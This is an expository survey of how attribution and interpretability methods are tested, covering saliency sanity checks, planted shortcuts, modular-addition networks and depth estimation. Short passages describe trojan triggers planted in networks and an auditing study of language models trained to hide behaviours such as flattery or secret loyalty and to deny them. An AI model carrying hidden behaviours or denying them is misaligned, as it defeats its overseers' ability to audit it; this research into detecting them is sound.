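The reply is therefore right when the claim concerns inputs like the altered one. For example, a test with a blank area is direct evidence of what the classifier does with incomplete scans. But the objection applies when an investigator uses an artificial input to explain a decision about an ordinary one. The fall from 0.832 to 0.003 is weak evidence that the classifier relied on the scenery around the freight car, because the grey areas could have caused much of the fall. Agarwal and Nguyen found that infilling an area often lowered the probability less than greying it out. Spoofing becomes a less likely explanation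 if an effect remains with several replacements that have different flaws.

An auditor of the disguised classifiers wants to know how they treat real people, so the objection applies to the audit too. If the auditor changed only the race in real records, and chose records that would still be plausible after the change, the altered records would be much harder for the detector to recognize than those LIME makes by adding random noise.

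## Tests on networks whose rule is already known

A saliency map of a photograph may look right only because it highlights the cow, which people expect a classifier to use. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes this as confirmation bias. Viewers will trust such a map even if the network actually uses the grass. If the map instead highlights the grass when the network uses the cow, they can't tell whether the map or the network is at fault.

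Researchers can check an attribution method by applying it to a network whose rule they already know and comparing the results with that rule. To get such a network, they can destroy the rule a network has learned, plant a new rule through the training data, or write a rule by hand and convert it into weights.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that an edge detector, which uses no neural network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They reasoned that if a map shows what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the map. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, and recomputed the maps after each step.

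The gradient changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, gave the same picture even when the whole network was random. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the signs of the scores quickly became unrelated to those from the original network.

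The outline remains visible because these two methods multiply by the input. For example, if four pixels have values (0, 0, 5, 5) and the trained network's gradient is (1, 2, 3, −1), gradient times input gives (0, 0, 15, −5). A random gradient of (−2, 1, −1, 2) gives (0, 0, −5, 10). If we ignore the signs, both maps are dark on the left and bright on the right, like the image.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so a network could only memorise them. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer.

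*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against using the weight test to rank methods. The test gives high scores to maps that change after randomisation, so a method that returned pure noise would score almost perfectly. The gradient may pass partly because its maps are noisy. A faithful map should also stay the same in some places. For example, if the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, do not respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them cannot make the output depend on it. When Binder and colleagues instead tested methods by covering the highest-ranked regions with blurred patches, guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient.

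The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on this task.

The test is more useful for rejecting a method than for choosing one, because a map that changes may still be wrong. Once every layer is random, the objection about intact lower layers no longer applies, and a map that still hasn't changed can't reflect what the network learned from its training data.

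### Planting a shortcut

A stricter test needs a feature that the network certainly relies on. Adding a watermark to every photograph of one class is not enough, because the network could still use the animal. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this by making the animal useless:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and give each photograph a random label, positive or negative.
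2. Add an artefact, such as a watermark, a blur or a shift in hue, to every photograph with a positive label.
3. Train a network on the result.
4. Keep the network if its accuracy on new photographs is far above 50%, which it can reach only by using the artefact.

Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. The researchers then measured what percentage of each map's total attribution, ignoring signs, fell inside the area that the artefact altered. It should have been close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, but the altered area covered 40% of the image on average, so a map of random values would have scored about 40%.

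The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, although a network can label a photograph negative because the watermark is missing. LIME, for example, hides parts of an image, so it can remove a watermark but can't add one. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) reports a similar gap for attribution applied to features inside the language model GPT-2 Small. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, attribution scored 0.792 at locating sentiment the researchers had inserted into a text and 0.520 at locating sentiment they had deleted.

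Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, which people sometimes read as attributions. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. The network classified over 97% of reviews correctly, so it must have used the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention.

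A method also needs to leave a feature unmarked when the network does not use it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell dogs from cats. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it. The table shows how often the networks gave a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat.

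| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92% | 79% |
| On half of each | 89% | 89% |

Only the first kind of network used the watermark as a clue, but all five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of LRP, gave the watermarked area about twice the image's average importance in both kinds. The presence of the watermark in a test image explained 45–67% of the variation in the area's score, depending on the method, while the choice between the two training sets explained only 2–3%. The methods gave the watermark even more importance in networks trained without any watermarks.

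Some of this attribution may be accurate. A network trained on the balanced set could respond to the watermark to cancel its effect on the pixels underneath. But someone looking for shortcuts would see much the same map either way. When Clark and colleagues recoded the images so that high numbers meant dark pixels, SHAP and the basic form of LRP gave the area less importance with the watermark than without it. For methods with a baseline of zero, recoding also changes the baseline from black to white, which may explain part of the reversal.

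*Hide and Seek* (2026) varied the strength of a planted shortcut by training classifiers with it at 11 rates, from 0% to 100%. As the rate rose, the networks relied less on the real content of the images. Attributions to real concepts from the paper's own method tracked this shift, as measured by accuracy, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two image collections. These correlations show that the attributions changed in the right direction across networks, but not that the attribution map for any one image was right.

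### Trojans

A trojan is a hidden trigger that someone plants in a network by altering its training data. The network behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in the input. An ordinary test set is little help in finding a trojan because it does not contain the trigger. Stephen Casper, who helped develop a benchmark for testing whether interpretability tools can find trojans, told Filan in an interview that discovering a trojan is an interpretability problem and removing it is a robustness problem.

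*Learn to Rank* (2026) planted a similar rule in a vision transformer by adding a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses. The altered transformer correctly classified every sunglasses image that had a circle. An attribution network trained on the original transformer at first highlighted ordinary image features, but its map shifted to the circle over five rounds of updates using the altered transformer.

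Attribution can also help distinguish trojaned networks from clean ones. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a method from Boston University that computes attribution maps for both kinds of network and trains a classifier on features of the maps. When tested on networks that detect malicious PDF files, the classifier ranked a trojaned network as more likely to be trojaned than a clean one in up to 99% of comparisons. However, the method needs known trojaned networks to train on, and detecting that a network has a trojan is easier than identifying the trigger.

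### Deletion and insertion scores

Most networks have no planted rule, so researchers often score an attribution map by testing its ranking of features on the network itself. For the deletion score, they remove the highest-ranked features first and record the output after each removal. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. For the insertion score, they start from a baseline and add the highest-ranked features first, so a large area is better.

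Suppose f = 0.6x1 + 0.3x2 + 0.1x3, every input is 1, and deleting an input sets it to 0. Deleting the inputs from largest weight to smallest takes f from 1 to 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the area under the curve is 0.33. The reverse order gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0, and an area of 0.67.

The score is circular when the attribution method also works by deletion. Single removal finds the values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 by setting each input to 0, and the test then does the same. Its ranking always produces the largest possible first drop, and when inputs don't interact, it gets the best possible score. If the zeros produce misleading outputs, the same error affects both the ranking and the test, so the score can't reveal it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) acknowledges this problem for language models and notes that a method that zeroes features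 should in theory set the upper limit on both scores.

Changing the replacement value can change which method scores best. For f = 2x1 + x2 at (1, 3), setting an input to 0 lowers f by 2 for x1 and by 3 for x2, so x2 should rank first. If the test instead lowers an input by 1, f falls by 2 for x1 and by 1 for x2, so x1 should rank first. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that for a linear model, when the test adds uniform noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad are the best methods on both scores. This agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that methods score better on tests whose perturbations resemble their own.

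Someone can also design a map to score well. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) attacked the scores this way, with a method named SHAPE. For a photograph of a rooster, SHAPE scored better than Grad-CAM on both deletion and insertion, with a deletion area 77% smaller and an insertion area almost 50% larger.

### Hand-written rules and benchmarks for transformers

*Tracr*, a compiler for transformers, converts a short program written by a person into a transformer's weights, so the rule is known for certain. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists one collection of 121 such programs and another of 86 programs with compiled transformers meant to be more realistic than *Tracr*'s. But *Tracr* (2023) warns that results may not carry over to trained networks. Compiled transformers are simpler than trained ones and store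 each variable separately, which probably makes them easier to interpret.

Benchmarks that use trained networks are more realistic, but their correct answers are less certain. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses subject-verb agreement, where grammar determines which word should control the verb, but a model could sometimes choose the right verb by relying on another nearby noun. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional networks and vision transformers, partly by whether the maps fall on the labelled object. If a network relied on the background, a faithful map would lose points. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) avoids this problem by placing six kinds of shape on the same set of backgrounds, so only the shape can reveal the class.

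No method does best on all of these tests. SHAP did best on the planted artefacts, but it was also among the methods that marked irrelevant watermarks. The gradient passes the randomisation test but does worse than guided backpropagation when researchers cover parts of the image. Zhou and colleagues recommend trying a method on a network with a planted feature similar to the suspected one, which is safer than trusting a general ranking.

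### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a shortcut

In most of these tests, the researchers knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether attribution also helps someone who doesn't. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of images. To check whether a network relied on the tag, they pasted it onto images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the tag if more than 85% of its answers then changed to the tagged class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

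The table shows how closely the maps for tagged images resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Identical maps score 1, and unrelated maps score close to 0.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
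| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For the dogs, the gradient's maps resembled the ideal map more closely when the network ignored the tag. Someone who suspects that a network relies on a tag would do better to paste the tag onto some images and see whether the answers change, as the researchers did to establish which networks relied on it.

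A map can highlight the tag only if the image contains it, and someone who does not suspect the tag may never look at a map of such an image. The methods also worked poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it, probably because a map marks locations and a blur has no distinct location.

In one study, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Without any explanation, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a shortcut was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. The only group that clearly rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures how much the output depends on a concept that the user names.

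*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may still detect unknown shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work that grouped similar attribution maps from across a whole dataset and found recurring shortcuts that nobody had specified in advance. A person still has to work out what the maps in each group have in common.

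Recent work on language models searches for unknown rules by trying many inputs. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which another model wrote varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity did less well. None of the tools was an input attribution method, so the results do not show how well attribution would have done.

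The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in up to 86.6% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but improved results only modestly on models that had learned it from example conversations.

Behaviours that nobody planted may be harder still. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in models' replies to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find the causes. They then tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity helped another AI predict which edits would change the behaviour. All three had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions here. Success on a planted rule may therefore overstate how well a tool will work on a rule that a network learned by itself.

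## From local responses to a claim about a heuristic

Suppose an investigator replaces the grass behind a cow with sand, sees the classifier's score fall from 1 to 0, and concludes that the classifier follows the grass rule. The observation concerns one picture, but the conclusion concerns every picture the classifier might receive. The full argument has four premises:

1. The output changes when the investigator changes feature F.
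2. The investigator changed only F.
3. The same pattern holds across the inputs of interest.
4. No rival rule predicts the same responses.

Therefore the network follows rule H.

The first premise is a measurement. Grey patches and other unnatural replacements mostly cast doubt on the second. The last two premises concern inputs and rules that the investigator has not tried, so no single experiment can establish them. For instance, the classifier might use grass only in daylight, and the joint rule a × g predicts the same fall from 1 to 0.

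Taken literally, the fourth premise is never true, because any finite set of responses fits infinitely many rules, such as the grass rule with an exception for one untested photograph. Investigators can exclude only the rival rules they have thought of, and they may have to give up the claim if someone later thinks of another.

### Whether the pattern holds on other inputs

The simplest way to support the third premise is to repeat the perturbation on many inputs. If removing the grass lowers the score in each of 300 photographs chosen at random from one source, the investigator can be 95% confident that it would do so in at least 99% of photographs from that source. The result might not hold for photographs from other sources.

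It is tempting to use an attribution score instead of running more tests. A bank's customer might read a positive share for income as meaning that a higher income would raise their credit score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such inferences can fail for integrated gradients and SHAP. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

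- It is complete, so the shares sum to the output minus the average baseline output.
- It is linear, which here means that if the network is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the share it would get if its function stood alone.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary over an interval around its actual value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside this interval. It also assumes that the possible networks are flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

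Three functions of a single input x show why the methods fail. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1.

| Function | Value at 0 | At 0.8 | At 1 | At 1.2 | Share of x | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25x − 1.25 ReLU(x − 0.8) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5x − 2.5 ReLU(x − 0.8) | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −1 |

Any complete method must give x a share of f(1) − f(0), which is 1 in all three cases. Yet near the input, the first function rises, the second is flat and the third falls. Conversely, two functions that are identical between 0.8 and 1.2 get different shares if they differ at 0. Adding functions of other inputs to any of the three examples still leaves x with a share of 1, because of linearity.

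Bilodeau and colleagues prove that examples like these exist for any two local behaviours someone might want to tell apart. Suppose a person uses the share to decide whether a function is rising or falling. In the worst case, the probabilities of correctly identifying a rising function and a falling one add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The gradient separates the three functions, and the paper proves that it always can within a small enough neighbourhood. However, it can't be relied on to predict the effects of larger changes.

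Training might rarely produce such awkward functions, so the researchers also tested real networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In one test, they used each method to predict whether raising a feature by up to 10% of its range would give a higher output than lowering it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to random guessing on images. The image test was demanding because each feature was a single pixel, so the result may not carry over to whole objects.

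Their remedy is to state exactly what one wants to know and then run the network on enough altered inputs to find out. For example, does the output change by more than 0.01 when a feature changes by up to 0.05? If the output can never change faster than the input, trying n random values in that range detects such a dependence with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01/0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ.

Five runs are enough for 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues give a figure of roughly 20,000 for ten features. The guarantee also depends on knowing a limit on how fast the output can change, and the known limit for a large network may be too loose to be useful.

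Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the network might be computing. The gradient at one point is not informative if the network could be any differentiable function, because the function could bend immediately beyond that point. It becomes informative if the function's gradient and curvature are known to be small, or if someone establishes that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. SHAP is likewise uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. These results cover whole classes of functions, and a particular trained network may be simpler than its class allows, but the investigator still needs some evidence that it is.

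### Which output to measure

Even the first premise can mislead if the investigator measures the wrong output. Most classifiers compute a score for each category, called a logit, and convert the logits z to probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of category i = exp(zi) / the sum of exp(zj) over all categories j.

Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this amount can be any function of the input. Someone can therefore give the logits almost any gradient without changing the predictions.

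Suppose a is 1 if a picture contains a cow and 0 otherwise, g is the same for grass, and a classifier's logits are 4a for "cow" and 0 for "no cow". The probability of "cow" is then 0.982 for a picture with a cow and 0.5 for one without, whatever the background. Adding 10g to both logits leaves these probabilities unchanged but raises the sensitivity of the "cow" logit to grass from 0 to 10. A saliency map of that logit would highlight the grass more than the cow. Replacing the grass would also lower the logit by 10, so perturbations of any size can mislead in the same way.

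*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this with an image classifier. Altering the network radically changed the Grad-CAM map computed from the logits but left the predictions and the map computed from the probabilities unchanged.

The point also matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. Srinivas and Fleuret asked why the logit gradients of ordinary classifiers look sensible when they could be arbitrary. They suggest that the logits also contain an implicit model of what the images in each category look like, and found that strengthening this model during training made the gradients clearer. If they are right, a clear gradient map may show what a typical picture of a cow contains instead of what the classifier uses to tell cows from other things.

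They recommend measuring the effect of removing pixels by the change in probability or accuracy. Probabilities saturate near 0 and 1, but the log-odds avoid both problems. In the example, the log-odds equal 4a with or without the added term, so their sensitivity is 4 to the cow and 0 to the grass.

### Same answers, same function, same procedure

The fourth premise depends on what counts as a different rule. Two networks can be alike in three ways:

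- They give the same outputs on the available data.
- They compute the same function, so they give the same output for every possible input.
- They follow the same procedure, so their internal steps match as well.

Networks that use the same procedure compute the same function, and so agree on the data. But networks can agree on the data while computing different functions, and they can compute the same function using different procedures.

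The cow rule and the grass rule agree on the training pictures but are different functions. Something similar probably happened in *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points were all accurate, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. If an attribution method depends only on the function a network computes, two networks with different maps must compute different functions.

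Perturbing inputs cannot distinguish two procedures that compute one function. For example, here are two ways to find the larger of two numbers x and y:

x + ReLU(y − x)

(x + y)/2 + ReLU(x − y)/2 + ReLU(y − x)/2

One way to compute the larger of x and y is to start from x and add the amount, if any, by which y exceeds it. Another is to start from the midpoint of x and y and add half the distance between them. The two methods give equal outputs for every x and y, so their gradients, occlusion effects and Shapley values are equal too, and testing more inputs would not distinguish the methods.

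Knowing a network's design can narrow the possibilities. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, two ReLU networks with the same number of units in each layer can compute the same function only if their weights match, apart from reordering the units and rescalings that cancel out. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every design whose input and hidden layers are at least two units wide includes networks whose function determines their weights to this extent, though other networks can have further redundancies. These theorems do not cover the two formulas above, which use different numbers of ReLUs. They also require knowledge of the whole function, and an investigator who perturbs a few hundred inputs knows much less.

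### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained networks to do modular addition, and these networks show what input gradients can and cannot distinguish. The two procedures that Zhong and colleagues describe, the Clock and the Pizza, place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, the number n sits at 30n degrees.

To add 9 and 5, the Clock adds their angles. The total is 270° + 150° = 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.

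The Pizza instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, and the Pizza picks the answer whose line is nearest to that point. For 9 and 5, the halfway point lies in the direction of 7, on the line through 7 and 1. This line belongs to the answer 2, because 1 + 1 and 7 + 7 both make 2 on a clock face.

For numbers m and n, the two procedures give a candidate answer c these scores:

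Clock: cos(30°(m + n − c))

Pizza: |cos(15°(m − n))| × cos(30°(m + n − c))

The right answer to 9 + 5 scores 1 under the Clock and 0.5 under the Pizza, but it ranks first under both. If the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, the point halfway between them is the centre of the circle, and the Pizza scores every answer 0. The real networks used 59 numbers, so there were no exact opposites. They also combined several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so a pair that was nearly opposite on one circle could be close together on another. Both kinds of network gave the right answer every time.

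The scores can still distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. A whole number cannot change by a tiny amount, so Zhong and colleagues differentiated the scores with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent m and n inside the network. The Pizza's scores depend only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients for m and n are identical. The Clock multiplies parts of one embedding by parts of the other, so the gradient for each number depends on the other number. On a single 12-number circle, the cosine similarity of the Clock's two gradients is cos(30°(m − n)). It is 1 for equal numbers, 0 for numbers three hours apart and −1 for opposite numbers, and averages 0 over all pairs.

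In a network with fixed attention weights, the similarity averaged 99.37%. This rules out the Clock but does not establish the Pizza, because any procedure that begins by adding the embeddings gives both the same gradient. A network with ordinary attention averaged 33.36%. Zhong and colleagues classed it as a Clock, but an ideal Clock would average about zero, so it may have been a mixture.

As evidence for the Pizza, they restricted the first network's embeddings to one circle at a time and compared how well the two formulas fit the scores. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75%.

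Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the two kinds of network use different procedures. They trained hundreds of networks and computed the gradient similarity for all of the roughly 205,000 combinations of m, n and c, where the original study had sampled 100. The values for networks with fixed attention overlapped with those for networks with ordinary attention, so gradient similarity did not always identify the design. In the published Clock network, they also found that the values entering the ReLU layer formed a filled disc, as in the Pizza, rather than the circle expected from the Clock. But their own statistics show that the two designs, as groups, differ very strongly in gradient similarity.

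*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) accepts that the networks differ in detail but describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Whether they share a procedure therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

### An algorithm inside a network may not decide its output

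*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* studies the neural network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without the search that normally assists it. To see how the network's choice developed, the researchers read out the move it would have made if the later layers had contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network found the winning move at an earlier layer but played a different one.

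The network's look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. A simple readout of its internal activity identified the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Cutting one attention connection, which carries information about that third move back to the first, lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Someone who knew only about the look-ahead would have wrongly predicted that the network would play the winning move in every one of these puzzles.

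To test whether a preference for safe play overrode the look-ahead, the researchers altered the activity of a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. In a separate collection, the same change let it solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The change may therefore work partly by favouring the aggressive moves that chess puzzles reward, and not only by restoring answers that the network had suppressed. The causal tests cover only one network.

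The training objective does not explain the override. When the researchers ran the search that produces the network's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move. Safe play is presumably a good heuristic in ordinary games, but it fails in these unusual positions.

A network's design doesn't prove what procedure it follows either. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, 2026) discusses networks whose layers mirror the steps of a known algorithm. After ordinary training, the weights may no longer carry out that algorithm. To address this, the researchers start from weights that implement it exactly and limit how far training can move them.

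### Checks that strengthen a claim

An investigator cannot test every rival rule, but can exclude many at once, for example by predicting the size of an effect as well as its direction. Removing the grass behind a cow lowers the score under the grass rule, the joint rule and the average rule, but the average rule predicts a fall of 0.5 and the others a fall of 1. Similarly, if a network judges an object's distance using the point where it meets the ground, the geometry of the camera predicts how many metres the estimate should change when the object moves in the image. A good numerical fit is weak evidence until it is compared with a rival's, since even the wrong formula accounted for 75% of the variation in the Pizza network.

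When two cues normally agree, the investigator needs an input in which they conflict. The cow on sand is one example. Another is a car moved higher in a road scene without being shrunk, so that its position suggests a greater distance but its size does not.

Most rules also imply that some changes should have no effect. Under the cow rule, changing the scenery must not change the score. A denoising network that has learned a smoothing filter whose weights sum to 1 must return a uniformly grey image unchanged. Failing such a test is strong evidence against the rule, but passing it may be only weak evidence for the rule, because different rules can predict the same result. For example, swapping the two numbers leaves the answer unchanged under both the Clock and the Pizza.

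A heuristic's predicted failures are often better evidence for it than its predicted successes, because any accurate rule would give the right answers but few would make the same mistakes. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was only 32.8% overall and fell to zero at specific differences between the two numbers, as the formula predicts. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Similarly, a protein language model that relies on stored statistics about related proteins should do worse on proteins with few known relatives.

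These checks concern the function the network computes. To test a claim about its procedure, such as that a transformer performs gradient descent, the investigator has to change the internal value that supposedly represents one step of the algorithm, make the same change in the algorithm itself, and compare the outputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind such tests, under which the network and the algorithm must respond alike to these changes.

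More than one algorithm can pass the test for the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested two candidate algorithms, and 159 ways of matching the network's internal values to an algorithm's steps passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks generally allowed more explanations, while training one network on several tasks at once allowed fewer.

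The test becomes almost worthless if the investigator can match values in any way they like. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a complicated enough translation can match any network to any algorithm. Such translations scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights. Allowing only linear translations avoids this problem, but Méloux and colleagues used simple translations and still found conflicting explanations. They recommend, among other things, requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

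## How a network judges distance from one image

A small car nearby and a large car far away can look identical in a photograph, so a single image does not determine distance. Neural networks still estimate distances in street scenes quite accurately. To find out how, van Dijk and de Croon changed one cue at a time in photographs and compared the networks' responses with the predictions of two formulas (*How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, 2019). Most of their experiments used MonoDepth, a convolutional network that estimates the distance at every pixel. The photographs came from KITTI, a dataset recorded from cameras on a car.

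### Two formulas for distance

Light travels in straight lines through a camera, so an object and its image form similar triangles. Let f be the camera's focal length in pixels. If an object of height H at distance Z is h pixels tall in the image, then h/f = H/Z, which gives the size rule:

Z = fH/h.

This rule requires the object's true height. A network could learn typical heights, since most objects in KITTI are cars, trucks or pedestrians.

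The position rule uses the point where the object touches the ground. If the camera is at height Y above flat ground, and the contact point is y pixels below the horizon in the image, then y/f = Y/Z, so

Z = fY/y.

This works for an object of any size, but the network needs the camera's height and the position of the horizon. When the camera is level, the horizon runs through the middle of the image. If the camera tilts and the horizon moves to y_h, the rule becomes Z = fY/(y − y_h), with y and y_h measured from the middle.

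Suppose f is 720 pixels, the camera is 1.6 m above the road and a car is 1.5 m tall. At 24 m, the car is 45 pixels tall and touches the road 48 pixels below the horizon. At 48 m, both numbers halve. The two rules therefore agree on ordinary photographs, as the cow rule and the grass rule did on the training pictures.

### The pasted cars

Van Dijk and de Croon cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI photographs and pasted them into other photographs in plausible places, such as an empty lane. To place a car at twice its original distance, they halved its size and its distance below the horizon. They made two further versions of each image, changing only the position in one and only the size in the other. They varied the relative distance from 1.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.1, using 1,862 combinations of object and scene.

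The table applies the two rules to the example car at a relative distance of 2.0 and gives MonoDepth's response in the experiment.

| Changed | Height in image | Pixels below horizon | Size rule | Position rule | MonoDepth's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 22.5 | 24 | 48 m | 48 m | about doubled |
| Position only | 45 | 24 | 24 m | 48 m | slightly more than doubled |
| Size only | 22.5 | 48 | 48 m | 24 m | unchanged |

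Position alone was enough for a rough estimate, and size alone had no effect. But the position rule is incomplete, because it predicts the same estimate in the first two rows, whereas MonoDepth's estimates were higher and more scattered when the car kept its original size. The size rule cannot explain the difference, because under that rule a larger image means a nearer car.

### Tilting the camera

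A network that uses the position rule could either find the horizon in each photograph or assume that it never moves. The assumption is nearly correct for a camera fixed to a car, because only bumps, braking and slopes shift the horizon.

Van Dijk and de Croon used MonoDepth's estimates for the road surface to find the horizon implied by its output. MonoDepth outputs disparity, the shift of a point between the views of two side-by-side cameras, which is proportional to 1/Z. On a flat road, the position rule implies that 1/Z increases linearly with distance below the horizon in the image. Extending this line to zero disparity, which corresponds to infinite distance, gives the horizon.

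Van Dijk and de Croon then compared the implied horizon with the true one. A slope of 1 would mean that the network corrected fully for the camera's tilt, and a slope of 0 that it assumed a fixed horizon. In unmodified photographs, the slope was 0.60, but the horizon moved by only about 10 pixels either way, and errors in measuring the true horizon can flatten such a slope. So they ran a second test, cropping each photograph at seven heights to move the horizon by up to 30 pixels, which imitated a tilt of two to three degrees. In the first version of their paper, they report a slope of 0.71 for this test.

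An incomplete correction causes larger errors for more distant objects. Suppose the horizon moves down by 10 pixels and the network corrects for 7.1 of them. The position rule then gives a distance of 22.6 m for the car at 24 m, and 42.8 m for the car at 48 m. Van Dijk and de Croon confirmed that the tilt changed the estimated distances to obstacles. They also cropped photographs at angles of up to 10 degrees to imitate a camera rolling sideways, and MonoDepth again underestimated the change.

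### The dark edge under an obstacle

When the researchers pasted a fridge and a dog into street scenes, MonoDepth did not reliably detect them, and its depth map showed flat road in their place, even though the position rule should work for any object standing on the road. To use the rule, the network has to recognize that an obstacle is there and find where it touches the road.

MonoDepth relies more on patterns of light and dark than on hue. Converting the photographs to greyscale raised its average relative error only from 0.124 to 0.130, but painting every object in the average colour of its class raised it to 0.244. The network also did not need a familiar shape to detect an object. It detected a black triangle and placed it at the distance implied by the triangle's lowest point.

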